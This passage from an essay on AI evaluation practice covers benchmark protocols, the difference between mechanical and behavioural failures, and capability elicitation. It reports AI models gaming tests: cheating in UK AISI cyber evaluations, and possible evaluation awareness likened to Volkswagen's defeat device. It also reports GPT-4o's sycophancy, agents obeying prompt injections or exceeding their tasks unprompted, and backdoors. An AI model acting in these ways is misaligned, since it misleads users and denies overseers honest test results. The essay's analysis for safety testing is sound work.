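The costs are misleading in the same way. A company could truthfully announce that its model had settled one of these problems for $47. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the scored run. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi wrote that one result OpenAI announced in August 2026 was fantastic for $2,000, but that readers should include the cost of any failed attempts.

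The extra attempts are still useful because they show that 3% was not the limit of Astra's ability. It solved three more problems when it had more money or more tries. If the task had been dangerous, this would have been the more important finding, because a determined attacker would not stop after spending $300.

Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some of a model's ability. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about unit distances, its argument took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. In Epoch AI's trial, a model that found a proof like this could run out of money while translating it into Lean and score nothing.

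By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI does not add outside solutions to any model's score. Someone who knew only the 3% score in September would have badly underestimated how many of these problems would be solved within two months. But the number of solved problems does not show how many attempts failed, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a model is to solve the next one.

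### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Even careful trials can produce very different results under different protocols. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Humans can solve all of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

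The main difference was in what Astra could remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains very little of the gap. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

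ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with features its maker built for it. Both scores are valid, but they are easy to misuse. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used a score of 99.9% to claim that the model had reached the top of the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, then compared that figure with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7%, so the fair comparison still shows an eightfold improvement.

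In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official Standard harness for discarding a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each time, using only a record of its moves and some brief notes. As the record grew, Sol could no longer see its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

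OpenAI's argument is convincing, even though the company had an obvious interest in a higher score. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, so the official harness put Sol at a disadvantage that many users would never encounter. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

The choice of harness depends on how the score will be used. Researchers comparing models can learn more from the Standard score. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should give more weight to the higher score, because an attacker can use whatever harness works best. The developer should choose the harness before testing starts. Otherwise it can run both and publish the high score to advertise a model or the low score to reassure people.

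### Marking at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, tests AI models on new problems that their developers did not write. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The contest's official markers graded Google DeepMind's solutions, and the contest's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions.

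OpenAI chose its own markers, which made its claim weaker when it was announced. But both companies published their solutions, so outsiders could check the mathematics, and there is little reason to doubt either score. Official marking could confirm that a proof was correct, but the organisers said they could not verify how much computing a company had used or whether people had helped. Google DeepMind's result therefore had new problems and independent scoring, but outsiders could not check its computing budget or number of attempts.

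### The Sergeant York gun

Armies faced the same difficulty long before AI companies did. The M247 Sergeant York was an American anti-aircraft weapon that Ford Aerospace developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A computer used radar to aim its two 40 mm guns, which were mounted on an old tank chassis. The Army wanted it to protect troops near the front from helicopters and low-flying aircraft, and planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion. To save time, the Army decided to start production before most of the testing.

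In February 1982, American and British officers, members of Congress and other guests gathered at Fort Bliss in Texas to see a prototype weapon. According to Today I Found Out's *Forgotten History* (2017), a popular account, the weapon aimed at the spectators' stands as soon as someone turned on its tracking system, and people trampled one another to get away. It could not fire without an order from the operator. After engineers worked on it for a while, it fired into the ground instead of at its target, a drone. A Ford Aerospace executive said that washing the vehicle before the demonstration had damaged the targeting system. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook jokingly wondered whether it ever rained in central Europe, where the Army might have had to use the weapon.

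The demonstration showed that the Sergeant York could fail badly, but not how often it would fail or whether it would have worked dry. The Army already had more systematic evidence from a test that began in November 1981. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, later testified that this test had indicated that Ford Aerospace had not corrected earlier faults as required.

The Army approved production in May 1982 despite the results of the test and the demonstration. Officials argued that the weapon had met most requirements and was making enough progress. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), a report on the whole programme, also found that the contract tied production orders to calendar dates instead of performance. The contract offered good fixed prices on those dates, so officials were under pressure to buy on schedule even when they knew about serious faults.

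The most thorough tests came three years after the demonstration. From December 1984 to May 1985, the Army tested production models against the contract's specifications, and they met 141 of the 163 tested. From April to June 1985, it put them through simulated battles, the first attempt to test the weapon under realistic conditions. The Army had decided that the Sergeant York would count as effective if the forces it protected suffered 27 to 36% fewer losses from air attack than with the older Vulcan gun. The testers completed 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each.

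The evaluators disagreed even though they had a criterion and a count of trials. One Army centre questioned the criterion because conditions varied so much between and within the trials. It gave more weight to the more than 1,200 separate opportunities to engage aircraft, and judged the Sergeant York ineffective. Another Army agency applied the criterion but left out trials in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the weapon had passed. The Army's official assessment rated the Sergeant York significantly better than the Vulcan.

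The Defense Department's new testing office, which Congress had created in 1983 to provide independent oversight, reviewed the same data and found that the Sergeant York did not adequately protect friendly forces. Helicopters could stay out of its range and still hit the troops it was defending. The weapon was also ready for use no more than 64% of the time, while the Army required 90%.

The agency may have had good reasons for excluding some trials, and the Defense Department told GAO that the Army's final assessment used additional, more valid results. But the dispute shows why a protocol should cover the analysis as well as the tests. If the Army had stated beforehand which trials it would exclude, nobody could have suspected it of choosing the exclusions to get a pass.

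Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, accepted the independent office's evaluation and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of the weapons. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Army had already spent $1.8 billion, and that Ford Aerospace said the Sergeant York had met the contract's specifications. But GAO counted 22 specifications that the weapon missed. The contract tests were formal trials, but they only measured whether the weapon met its specifications, and meeting all of them would still not have helped troops against helicopters that stayed out of range.

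The 1985 tests also had limits. Before the cancellation, John Krings, the head of the independent office, wrote to a congressman that the tests in which the weapon fired at target aircraft had "significant" limitations, the Los Angeles Times reported. The tests were still far more informative than the demonstration, because they put the weapon through many battles, compared it with the Vulcan, and measured how often it broke down.

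### The case for demonstrations

Formal trials take time and money. Weinberger's final series of tests cost $54 million. A demonstration can be much faster, and a researcher who sees a model do something alarming can show a colleague the same day. But demonstrations can also be expensive, because a company that shows one success may have paid for many failures first. Epoch AI spent at least eleven times as much on all its attempts as on the scored run.

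Demonstrations can also reveal unexpected abilities, which formal trials can easily miss because testers have to choose the tasks in advance. OpenAI announced its unit distance result in May 2026, more than three months before Epoch AI published its trial. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, and presents its benchmark of open problems as a way to answer some of the remaining questions. Safety testers can also start with an unexpected observation and then design a formal test, as OpenAI did when it turned the unexpected failures of its model for long tasks into new tests.

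A developer can reasonably delay a release because of one convincing demonstration of harm, but needs more evidence than one convincing demonstration of good behaviour to approve it. Refusing to release any model with a known jailbreak, however, would stop every release, since UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. A developer can instead hold the model back until a trial has measured how often the harm occurs and how much skill and money it takes to cause it.

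## Mechanical failures and behavioural failures

Ford Aerospace blamed washing for the Sergeant York's failure at its demonstration, a problem that a repair might have fixed. But helicopters could stay out of the weapon's range even when every part of it worked, and only a different design could have fixed that. AI systems also sometimes fail because something is broken, or do harm while everything in them works.

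A mechanical failure occurs when a system does not work as built, because of a fault in its code, hardware, configuration or serving (the infrastructure that carries users' requests to a model and returns its answers). A behavioural failure occurs when the system works as built but does something its makers or users did not want. Engineers have no standard pair of terms that exactly matches these working definitions.

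A fairly simple test can distinguish mechanical from behavioural failures in a language model. An engineer can run the same weights on equipment that is known to work and repeat the request many times. If the problem disappears, the fault was probably in the system running the model. If it persists, it probably comes from what the model learned in training.

### Related definitions

Safety engineers distinguish random from systematic failures, for example in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded, such as when a memory chip wears out. A systematic failure follows from a mistake in the design, the software or a procedure, and recurs whenever the same conditions occur. Engineers can protect a system against random failures by adding a spare part, but a spare with the same design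 mistake will fail in the same way.

Mechanical failures can be random, such as a chip wearing out, or systematic, such as a coding error. Behavioural failures are nearly always systematic, because they result from how the developer trained the model. They can still look random, because a model generates its words partly by chance and may misbehave in only some of its answers. A second copy of the model does not protect against these failures, because it has the same weights.

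Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, comes closer to the idea of a behavioural failure when she argues that many accidents happen without any component failing. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a false signal from sensors in the legs, which could briefly register a touchdown when the legs unfolded. The software would then have shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could do this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The lander could have crashed even if the sensors and the software had each passed their own tests.

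Leveson argues that a reliable system can be unsafe. The problem is worse for general-purpose AI models because engineers have no complete set of requirements to correct.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) defined one kind of behavioural failure, the "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order now requires federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explains. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. The rules can be implicit, and the incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company.

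"Uninstructed" excludes anything the operator or an adversary directed the agent to do. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to send its user's passwords to a stranger, and it obeys. This is a prompt injection, and the agencies count the resulting action as instructed. They treat backdoors, hidden triggers deliberately built into a model, the same way. Lawyers analysing the definition for the National Law Review concluded that the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

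Only some behavioural failures are therefore control incidents. An agent that obeys a prompt injection may be working as built and still do something its user did not want. A chatbot that flatters people also fails behaviourally, but it usually doesn't break any limit on its task.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company called the exclusion of prompt injections and backdoors a blind spot for the organisations that agents might harm. Victims have little reason to care who instructed the agent, but the developer does, because an agent that obeys strangers needs better defences against hostile text, while one that exceeds its task unprompted may have learned the wrong thing in training. The exclusion makes sense in guidance about agents that exceed their tasks unprompted, but a developer that looked only for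 control incidents before a release would miss the serious danger from prompt injections and backdoors.

A mechanical fault and a behavioural failure can also occur together. NIST, NSA and CISA give the example of an agent that exploits a misconfiguration caused by human error. The misconfiguration is mechanical, and the agent's unauthorised use of it is behavioural. Fixing the configuration prevents that exploit, but the agent may look for another.

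NIST may group failures differently in its general guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also separates attacks on AI systems from these other harms. This grouping would put a broken server in the same category as an agent that exceeds its task. That may suit incident responders, who have to stop the harm before they know its cause, but testers need to know which kind of failure they are looking for.

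### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three infrastructure bugs and denied that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

The first bug sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From 5 August, it misdirected about 0.8% of these ordinary requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers accidentally misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

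Some users had much more trouble than others, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud platform, the share of misrouted requests stayed below 0.0004%.

The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and code the model wrote might contain obvious mistakes.

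The third bug also affected the choice of tokens. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then choosing at random among the likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to quickly find the most likely tokens. A flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the flaw. In late August, engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The errors then depended on factors such as how many requests the chips processed together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

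These were mechanical failures. Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the incorrect setting and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. None of these repairs involved retraining a model.

Anthropic's usual checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to small groups. They missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still be correct. The evaluations were also too noisy. If a tester had sent 1,000 benchmark questions through the public service in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight answers had changed from correct to wrong, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. The score of a model that answers about 80% of such questions correctly can easily vary by more than that from one random set of 1,000 to another.

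The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day.

More thorough testing before release would not have found these bugs in Sonnet 4, because Anthropic released the model in May and the first bug appeared in August. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users. It also asked people to keep reporting problems, since their reports had helped isolate the causes.

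### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update.

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate the model's answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, much like the parts in Leveson's accidents. In a shorter account a few days earlier,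 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

The update did well in most of its tests. OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results, including those on behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

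OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests used in the launch decision measured it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered misuse by malicious users. OpenAI was also working on tests of deception and false statements, but had used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

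The A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers, because the training had partly rewarded user approval. A model that has learned to please users will probably please those in an A/B test too, whether its answers are good or merely flattering. OpenAI could have followed up the testers' unease by giving the old and new versions messages from people with bad plans or false beliefs and comparing how often each version agreed. The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight, though, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless.

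By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT's model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

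Going back to the old version removed the new flattery but did not correct the training that had produced it. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to experts, fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is proxy measurements or testers' judgement.

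### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a harder case, because their software did something its makers wanted. In official emissions tests, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's software recognised these conditions from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Volkswagen had installed this software, which regulators call a defeat device, in about 11 million cars worldwide.

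No part of these cars was broken, and they behaved as their maker intended. This was still a behavioural failure, because the working definition covers what users want as well as what the maker wants, and many owners thought they had bought a clean car. A developer's own tests, however well designed, are unlikely to expose behaviour that the developer intends.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by changing the test conditions. They put portable measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens they tested emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Repeating the laboratory test, even thousands of times, would have produced the same clean result.

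Volkswagen at first described the problem as mechanical, blaming technical issues and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to fix it. California's regulators tested the recalled cars and found that emissions were still too high. They refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015.

An AI model that recognised it was being tested (called evaluation awareness) could behave differently without anyone programming it to. This difference in behaviour would be harder to prove than Volkswagen's deception, because a model has no separate code that an investigator could identify as the defeat device.

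### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it published antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Four days later, xAI apologised and said that an update to the software around the model had inserted outdated instructions, which were active for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI had identified the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions. It removed the outdated code and said that the underlying language model was not the cause.

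If xAI's account is right, inserting the instructions was a mechanical failure, because it was a configuration fault. What followed was a behavioural failure, because the computers ran the model correctly and the model followed its instructions to a result that xAI did not want.

xAI's defence of the model is only partly convincing. The instructions asked for bluntness and for a matching tone, and neither amounts to a request to praise Hitler. A model with better training might have been rude to people without imitating extremists. Removing the instructions was the right emergency repair, but it left open the possibility that some other innocent-looking sentence would have a similar effect.

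The test of moving the weights to working equipment also gives a mixed result in this case. The model would have kept praising Hitler on any server while it had the outdated instructions, but would presumably have stopped if given its previous ones. Testers therefore have to say whether they are judging the model alone or the model with its instructions.

### The objection that everything is mechanism

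A sceptic could reply that all software behaviour is mechanical, and that behavioural failures are just bugs that engineers do not yet know how to locate. A model's flattery comes from a computer doing exact arithmetic on stored numbers, and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was as concrete a cause as Anthropic's faulty routing. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the incident was a "personality bug".

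A mechanical fault can cause a behavioural failure. In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a bug had reversed the sign of the reward during training of a small language model, so that training favoured the answers people had rated worst. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write little else. The bug was in the training code, but the finished model would have produced the same text on any working computer.

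The distinction is still useful because the two kinds of failure need different repairs and different tests. After the researchers corrected their code in 2019, they still had to retrain the model, whereas the same weights gave good answers again once Anthropic corrected its routing. In the 2019 case, a check of the servers running the finished model would have found nothing wrong, but anyone who read a few of its answers would have noticed the problem immediately.

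Whether a failure is mechanical or behavioural depends on what counts as the system. The reversed sign was a mechanical failure if the system includes the training software, while the explicit text was a behavioural failure if the system is only the finished model. Testers can deal with this weakness in the definitions by stating which part they are judging.

### Different tests for different failures

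Testers look for mechanical faults mostly by keeping the prompts the same and varying the hardware and software that process them. Stress tests put a system under heavy traffic or give it very long inputs. Regression tests repeat the same checks after every change. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them, so it can send identical prompts to each and compare the results. Testers can use the output of a working installation as the standard, so they don't have to decide what a perfect answer would be. Some faults appear only after release, so the company has to continue these checks on the live service.

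To find behavioural failures, a tester mostly keeps the machinery the same and varies the situation. Asking one question a thousand times gives a good estimate of how the model answers that question, but little evidence of how it would answer a different person with more at stake. A test for sycophancy could present the same false claim from a confident user, an anxious one and an angry one, and then repeat it late in a long conversation. The tester should also vary the incentives, especially by creating cases in which the behaviour that training rewarded conflicts with what the developer wants. In Apollo Research's insider-trading experiment, for example, an illegal trade looked like a way to save a fictional company from bankruptcy.

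| Case | What went wrong | Lasting repair | What a test had to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, August 2025 | Faulty routing, a wrong setting and a compiler flaw | Correct the routing, setting and code | Servers, chips and traffic |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training rewarded agreement too much | Change the training | Users' beliefs, moods and plans |
| Volkswagen diesels | Software weakened emission controls on the road | Replace the software and, in some cars, parts | Driving conditions |
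| Grok, July 2025 | Outdated instructions, which the model took to extremes | Remove the instructions and train the model to resist similar ones | Instructions and the tone of users' posts |

Mistaking one kind of failure for the other can lead to a bad release decision. A mechanical fault can make a model look less capable than it is, as may have happened with the early version of o1. If a model gets a low score on a test of a dangerous ability, testers should rule out mechanical faults before they treat the score as reassuring. The opposite mistake is to dismiss bad behaviour as a temporary glitch, restart the system and release the model unchanged.

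The results also stay valid for different lengths of time. A check of the servers may be out of date after the next software update, even if the model hasn't changed. A behavioural test applies more widely, because copies of the same weights should behave alike when they receive the same instructions and tools. But companies often change those instructions and tools after release. A few lines of text changed Grok's behaviour within hours, so a developer that edits a model's standing instructions should repeat the behavioural tests even if the weights are unchanged.

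## Testing what a model can do

A model may score below its real ability because of a mechanical fault, an unclear prompt, a missing tool, a small computing budget or a refusal. Testers who need to know how dangerous a model could be therefore work on elicitation, which means giving the model the prompts, tools, computing power and other help it needs to show its full ability.

### How testers build a capability evaluation

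Testers usually start from a harm, such as a break-in at a company, and look for tasks that need the same skills but hurt nobody. UK AISI has a suite of "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Scoring is simple, because the model either finds the string or doesn't. To measure difficulty, the institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

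Testers then decide how much help to give the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes three simple kinds of help, used on five sets of tasks. Each model could use 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual limits. When the record of its work grew too long, the model summarised the early part and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. Allowing more than one answer raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

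A model that fails a task might have succeeded with more help, so its score is a lower bound on its ability. Refusals lower the score further, so testers often ask for a version with fewer safeguards. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and one it calls "railfree".

Some tests give a model help that a real user could not. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task with and without telling the model whether its answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A programmer can get similar feedback by running the code, but someone with an unanswered academic question has nobody to check each guess. The researchers also counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Their scores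 are lower bounds for a user who can recognise a correct answer, but may be too high for one who can't.

### "The Last Ones"

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, while a real attack combines many of them. UK AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that represents a company. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must identify the machines on the network, exploit their weaknesses, steal passwords, move between machines, and reverse-engineer a program. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

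The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. UK AISI reports the average number of steps completed per attempt and the number of attempts that completed all 32. The step count separates models that would otherwise all score zero. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never finished the range but completed 16 steps on average, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The harness gave the models feedback only on whether they had completed the whole task.

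UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in separate reports.

| Model version | Published in 2026 | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |

The finding that "Mythos Preview" completed the range in three of ten attempts therefore applies only to the older version. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic rolled out the newer version to its partners, so the April result understated the capability of the model they could use. Chance may explain some of the difference, since ten attempts is a small sample.

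The early checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps across ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the seven that failed averaged about 18, more than half of the attack. But the steps do not all matter equally. An attacker who completes 31 steps might leave without the data, or might already have stolen passwords that are worth more than the data.

The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in some ways, because nobody defends it and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that the early checkpoint could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the checkpoint would succeed against good defences. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research organisation RAND, calls for tests with active defenders. RAND also saw one model save time and money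 by using the progress a different model had made on the same target. Testers therefore have to reset a range after each attempt, or a later model may get credit for an earlier one's work.

### Raising the computing limit

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to during training. Testers usually limit it by capping the number of tokens. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate on UK AISI's cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose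 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

This could change a release decision. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget could miss that the model had crossed a threshold for dangerous ability. The larger budget cost UK AISI about $10 per attempt on average. At that price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its full suite would cost about $3,550, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models.

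Low token caps affect long tasks most. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later analysis of cyber and software tasks, found that the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour needed millions. No model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do it, however many attempts they made.

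The same problem affects time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. When UK AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is uncertain, because in May the longest task in the suite took an expert only 12 hours. The larger budget also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

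UK AISI still uses the 2.5-million cap to compare models over time, because without it the newest models solve nearly everything and the horizon becomes impossible to calculate. The cap therefore makes sense for tracking progress, but the higher figure matters more for a decision about risk, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 scores.

More tokens do not help with every task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. This fits the cyber results but is not the whole explanation, because models also had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam and still gained 12 points when the limit rose from 64,000 to 5 million tokens.

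### What a claim of inability requires

A developer may justify releasing a model by claiming that it lacks a dangerous ability. That claim has to hold for any prompt, tool or budget a determined user might try, so a low test score is not enough to support it. Testers also have to rule out refusals, deliberate underperformance and mechanical faults as causes of the low score. They need a harness about as good as an attacker could build, and they have to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving.

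To judge when that has happened, McFadyen and colleagues measure how much the final doubling of the budget adds to the score and convert it into a gain per tenfold increase. They call the remaining growth weak if that gain is below one percentage point, meaning the final doubling added less than about 0.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off in this way on "The Last Ones" without finishing it, and the researchers think it had probably reached a real limit. But a flat curve applies only to the harness that produced it. The researchers used one harness and deliberately simple methods, and they warn that better ones might raise the scores.

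The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is easiest to defend when the model fails at much simpler tasks. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, so testers did not need to use 100 million tokens to conclude that these models could not take over a network. The claim becomes harder to defend as models approach the dangerous ability, which is also when the decision matters most.

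UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", shows how quickly such a claim can go out of date. It simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete it. UK AISI warned that this does not necessarily show the model is weak at attacking control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and never fully faced the rest. The testers could have learned more by starting some attempts beyond that point.

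In May, UK AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. Further training may have created this ability, so the result does not prove that it was hidden in the early checkpoint. But a claim based on the April result that the model could not complete the task would have been wrong about the newer version within weeks, so such claims should name the exact version tested.

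### Cheating in capability tests

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts a model as cheating when it breaks a task's explicit rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Common examples include searching the internet for a solution and attacking systems outside the test.

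The institute used another language model to look for cheating in the records of its cyber tests, and checked this monitor against examples that people had identified. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often each of the five models attempted to cheat: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. The true rates may be higher because the monitor could have missed some attempts.

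These rates count attempts to cheat, so they do not show how much cheating raised the scores. If every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had turned a failure into an apparent success, its score would have been about 14 points too high. UK AISI reviews the transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and to the best of its knowledge no model has got away with cheating in the published results, though reviewers may have missed some.

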